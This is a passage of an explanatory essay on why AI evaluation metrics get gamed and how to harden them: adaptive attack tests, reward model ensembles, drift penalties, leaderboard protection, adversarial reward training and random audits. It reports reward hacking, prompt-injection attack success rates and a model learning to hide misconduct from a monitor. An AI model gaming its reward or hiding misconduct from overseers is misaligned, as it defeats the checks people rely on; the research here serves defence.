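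The objection is weaker when the company only wants to know how each metric will work with its own chatbot and 1,000 drafts per question, because the test measures that directly. The test is also far better than random testing at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas an agent that looks for the fault may find it quickly.

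The time and computation required are a more practical problem. Jain's 945 battles needed about 26,000 calls to language models and 104 hours of running time. The tax company's test has five runs of ten answers for each combination of four metrics and three budgets, so the accountant has 600 answers to grade, which takes 200 hours. Grading 200 answers for a static evaluation would take 67 hours, and the company could reuse those grades for any new metric. Adding a fifth metric to the adaptive test would take another 50 hours of grading, because it selects different answers.

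Testing only the metrics with the best static results would save money, but it could exclude metrics that do better once the agent adapts. In the invented example, B came last on the fixed sample, so it would never have reached the adaptive test. A better way to save money is to start with the largest budget the company expects to use, where the ranking is most likely to differ from the static one, and to add runs only for metrics that come out close together.

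Critics can also object that the tests give an attacker unrealistic access. Full knowledge is a reasonable default for security, since a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything will withstand one who knows less. This reasoning doesn't apply to rankings, because coarse scores mainly hinder an agent that searches by trial and error, so a coarse metric's rank could depend on the access the tester grants. Jain and colleagues found that details of the test setup have large effects, with attacks succeeding in 57% of battles when the defender forgot earlier rounds and in 31% when it remembered them. It is sensible to test with the access the real agent will have, and to report results under full access separately as a stress test.

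An adaptive test can itself become a target, because a developer who knows which attacker a benchmark uses can prepare a defence for that attacker alone. An experiment by He and colleagues, in which they trained the Qwen agent on attacks from one adaptive attacker, shows how this might look. The average success rate of fixed attacks that the agent hadn't seen in training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a different adaptive attacker still succeeded 40% of the time. A benchmark that used only the first attacker would have exaggerated the improvement.

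Jain's benchmark has some protection against this. Its attackers write new text in every battle, so memorising old attacks has limited use. In its open competition, participants developed their systems on ten scenarios before the organisers scored those systems on the other 21. The held-out scenarios are now public, which weakens the protection. Anyone who runs such a test repeatedly will have to keep replacing both the scenarios and the attackers.

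## Can a metric be made harder to game?

Developers can make a metric harder to game, but most known remedies only delay the damage. They work best against errors specific to one reward model or one set of test questions, and worst against flaws that all the available metrics share. Some also lower a metric's accuracy on a fixed sample, as the pass mark did in the tax example, so a developer who chooses metrics by that accuracy would reject these remedies.

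### Combining several metrics

Suppose that each of five metrics wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, and the company sends out an answer only if at least three of the five pass it. If the metrics err independently, the chance that a bad answer gets through is about

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001

where 10 is the number of ways to pick three metrics out of five. If all five err on the same answers, the chance is still 0.01, a thousand times higher. An agent that tries 1,000 bad answers then has a 1% chance of getting one past the independent metrics, but is almost certain to get one past the identical ones.

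Even a small overlap in the metrics' errors removes most of the protection from combining them. If the five metrics share only a tenth of their errors, one bad answer in 1,000 scores well on all five, and the agent has a 63% chance of finding one in 1,000 tries.

Averaging scores has a similar limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors are equally spread and correlate at ρ on average. Averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as

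J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges would. At a ρ of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If five judges all add a point for flattery, their scores look exactly as they would if flattering answers really were a point better. Only an outside check, such as the accountant's, makes it possible to distinguish the two cases. But if that check is noisy, one grade that is too low makes all five judges seem to have overrated the answer. A second grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's makes it possible to separate this noise from a real shared flaw.

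#### How much ensembles help

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As in the gold-model experiments, they treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

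Suppose one of the five models wrongly gives a bad answer 5, while the other four give it 2. All five give a good answer 2.5. The averages are 2.6 for the bad answer and 2.5 for the good one, so averaging picks the bad answer. The lowest scores are 2 and 2.5, so the second rule picks the good answer. The third rule subtracts half the variance from the average. The bad answer's variance is 1.44, which lowers its result to 1.88, while the good answer stays at 2.5 and is picked. If all five models had given the bad answer 5, all three rules would have picked it.

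With up to 12,500 drafts to choose from, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30%. When the team flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters, the advantage rose to 70% or more. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n, but plain averaging showed some when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but the team also needed a small drift penalty to stop it completely.

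Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy on a fixed test of summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 drafts, they disagreed more than half the time.

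Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did best. The summaries they selected beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons judged by a larger reward model, against 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. But some flaws appeared in every member of an ensemble. Training a chatbot for helpfulness raised the share of answers in list format to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data. Training a summarization model for quality doubled the length of its summaries, while training it for factual accuracy made them shorter and led it to leave out numbers.

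Differences in the labels may explain why the two studies disagree. Coste's label noise was random, so it didn't favour any particular trick. Human raters slightly preferred longer summaries, a bias that all the reward models could learn and that training then amplified.

Using judges from different companies doesn't remove the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model on the average verdict of four judges from four model families. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the judges' average score kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that the average of all possible members would produce. If that average is biased, adding members only brings the model closer to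 the biased result.

The main drawback of an ensemble is expense, since every answer needs several scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in small added parts. Such members probably share more of their flaws too. In all these experiments, the trained models adapted to the combined score itself, so the tests were adaptive, but none used an attacker who studied the members for common weaknesses.

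### Limiting how far the agent goes

A developer can leave the metric alone and limit the pressure on it. In reinforcement learning, this usually means the KL penalty described earlier, multiplied by a weight λ. The model that does best under this penalty gives each answer y a probability

P(y) proportional to P₀(y) × exp( M(y) / λ )

where P₀(y) is the starting probability and M(y) is the metric's score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this formula to show why weak penalties are dangerous. If the metric overrates an answer by one point, the answer's weight is too high by a factor of exp(1/λ). That factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, 148 when λ is 0.2, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

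An ensemble of reward models allows a weaker penalty. In Coste's experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced the final quality. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced quality.

#### A stricter measure of drift

A KL penalty gives no guarantee if the metric's errors have a heavy tail. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of P/P₀ − 1 over what the trained model does. They prove that if the metric correlates with true quality at r under the base policy, then

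true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

with both gains in standard deviations. For example, if r is 0.9, χ² is 1 and the proxy score rises by one standard deviation, true quality rises by at least 0.63. With the same rise in the proxy score, the guarantee disappears once χ² exceeds about 5.3.

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the shift towards extreme outputs had a KL divergence of only 0.013 but a χ² divergence of about 1,000, so a χ² penalty would rule it out.

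Static evaluation is useful here because it measures the correlation r, which determines how strong the penalty must be. Under the theory, the penalty's weight should be proportional to √(1 − r²), which is 0.44 for an r of 0.9 and 0.80 for an r of 0.6. Missing a rare flaw in the evaluation need not change the weight much. The flaw that ruined metric A lowered its r only from 0.90 to 0.88, which would raise that factor from 0.44 to 0.47.

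Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. In long tasks, small changes to each action can add up. For example, a controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range. The team therefore also penalised policies for drifting from the base policy in the situations they reached. The table gives median true scores; higher is better.

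| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
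| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the one it started from. The χ² penalty prevented this on all five tasks, but it also limited real improvement. It achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true score on the insulin task, but only 11% on the pandemic task. For the chatbot, where drift in actions and drift in situations are the same, the χ² penalty's lead over KL is too small to distinguish from chance.

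These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because the team reported each penalty at the strength that gave the best true score. A developer would need trusted grades to find that strength. The penalties also apply only to the developer's own training, so they don't stop an outside company from tuning its model to a public benchmark.

#### Early stopping

Early stopping limits pressure without changing the training objective. The developer stops training near the peak of true quality and keeps the best version, but needs trusted grades to find that peak. Grading 50 answers at each of ten points in a training run would take the accountant 167 hours. The company would then need fresh grades for the winning version, because picking the best of ten checkpoints is itself best-of-n selection.

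### Showing the agent less

An agent can't easily fit its outputs to feedback it doesn't receive. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, uses this principle. Contestants predict hidden labels, and a public leaderboard scores their predictions on part of the test set. Kaggle holds back the rest for the final ranking, so fitting predictions to the public part doesn't help contestants win prizes.

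The public scores can still become misleading. Each exact score reveals a little about the hidden labels, and a contestant who submits many guesses can combine this information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulates a contestant with no predictive ability who raised a public score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions to a test of 1,000 items.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule that releases less information. The organiser picks a step size η and compares each submission with the contestant's best published score:

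- If the new score is higher by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, publish the old score again.

If the step is 0.01 and the published score is 0.80, a submission that scores 0.807 leaves the published score unchanged, while one that scores 0.823 moves it to 0.82. The contestant can't tell whether the first submission was slightly better or much worse. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the published score can change only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the contestant makes.

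This greatly slows the growth of the error. For k submissions and n test items, an attack on exact scores can produce an error proportional to √(k/n), while the Ladder's error is at most proportional to

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

With 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and increases the second by about 13%.

Blum and Hardt also simulated an attack adapted to exploit the Ladder's feedback. It produced only a small error, while Kaggle's usual method gave random guesses a high score. They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few places among the top ten, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The rule therefore reduced static accuracy very little, but the replay couldn't show a benefit either, because contestants had hardly overfitted.

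Zheng found two weaknesses in the Ladder. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets its own step size, but a contestant who knows how it works can defeat it. The fixed-step version is safer, but a contestant with M accounts can multiply the error bound by the cube root of M. If the contestant uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. A company that tests 27 versions of a model under separate code names is doing much the same thing. Zheng also estimates that reliable steps of 0.1 require about a thousand test items, and steps of 0.01 about a million.

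Withholding feedback protects against fitting to particular test items, but not against exploiting a judge that favors empty answers, since a single submission is enough to benefit. Hidden tests also prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair or the answers correct. Feedback can't be withheld when a developer trains a model on the metric, because the training uses the score.

### Renewing the metric

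Fresh test questions remove the benefit of fitting to the old ones, but they don't fix errors in the scoring itself, as noted for ImageNet. They also take time to write and check, and scores from different sets of questions are not strictly comparable.

A reward model also goes out of date because it learns from answers by an early version of the language model, then has to score answers by later versions. Retraining it after every step would take a lot of computation. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied mathematical verifiers, propose R2M, a method that needs less computation.

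R2M also gives the reward model the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing an answer. A small added module combines these with what the reward model computes from the text. After each training step, R2M updates only this module and the final scoring layer, treating the highest-scored answer to each question as preferred and the lowest-scored as rejected. This adds little computing time and requires no new human labels.

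Llama-3-8B trained with R2M reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for the same training with a fixed reward model. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

These results are good, but they don't establish that R2M is hard to game. AlpacaEval relies on an LLM judge, the same kind of judge that gave null models undeserved high scores. R2M also learns from its own ranking. If a flattering answer already gets the highest score, the update treats that answer as the preferred one and may strengthen the error. Because the score now depends on the language model's internal state as well as its text, training might also raise the score through that state, and the experiments did not include an agent that tried to do so.

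### Training the metric on its own failures

A developer can also search for outputs that a reward model overrates and train the model to reject them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated both steps. They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, pairing each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred. They then retrained the reward model from scratch.

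The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters. Some of these models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. After two rounds of search and retraining, the same search no longer worked. Developers could then train a language model on the improved reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

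This is better evidence than a static test because both the search and the later training adapted to the reward model. But the search looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it can't find a flaw they share. The old search failed after two rounds, but a new one might still succeed, as He and colleagues' test with a second attacker showed.

Each round requires a full reinforcement learning run and a newly trained reward model. A static test might not show the improvement, since few ordinary answers contain random text in the middle, so a developer who looked only at static accuracy could easily decide the extra training was pointless.

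### Random audits

A trusted grader who checks a random sample can make gaming unprofitable without checking everything. Suppose the tax company buys its answers from a supplier and pays a bonus for each one that scores well on metric A. Let G be what the supplier gains by gaming one answer, F the penalty if the accountant catches it, a the share of answers that the accountant audits, and c the chance that an audit exposes a gamed answer. A supplier who is caught loses the gain as well, so gaming one answer is worth

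(1 − a × c) × G − a × c × F

on average. This falls to zero when the audit rate reaches

a = G / ( c × (G + F) )

The table applies this to 3,000 answers a day, at twenty minutes per audit.

| Penalty | Audit rate if every audit exposes gaming | Audit rate if 80% do | Accountants' hours per day at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 62.5% | 625 |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 12.5% | 125 |
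| 99 times the gain | 1% | 1.25% | 12.5 |

Large penalties make audits affordable, but accountants sometimes condemn honest answers, and the suppliers of those answers would pay the large penalty too. Audits also fail if the grader is easy to mislead. In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, raters approved 65% of the trained model's wrong answers about passages, so c would be 0.35. With a penalty equal to the gain, the formula gives an audit rate of 143%, so gaming would be profitable even if the company audited every answer.

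An audit, unlike a hidden test, works better when the agent knows about it. The severe instruction in Dreadnode's tests reduced cheating, perhaps partly because it included a warning about monitoring.

The same formula applies when a developer trains a model and subtracts the penalty from its reward, but penalties may come too rarely to teach the model much. Suppose each training step produces 256 answers, 2% of them are gamed, and the metric rewards every gamed answer. With an audit rate of 1%, the accountant sees a gamed answer about once in 20 steps. By then the model has received about 100 undeserved rewards. A penalty of 99 times the gain offsets those rewards on average, but training may have made gaming much more common before the first penalty arrives.

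Feeding the audits back into training is risky because a model trained against a monitor can learn to hide misconduct instead of stopping it. The company should therefore keep some of the accountant's grades out of training and use them only to check whether the remaining audits still catch what they should.
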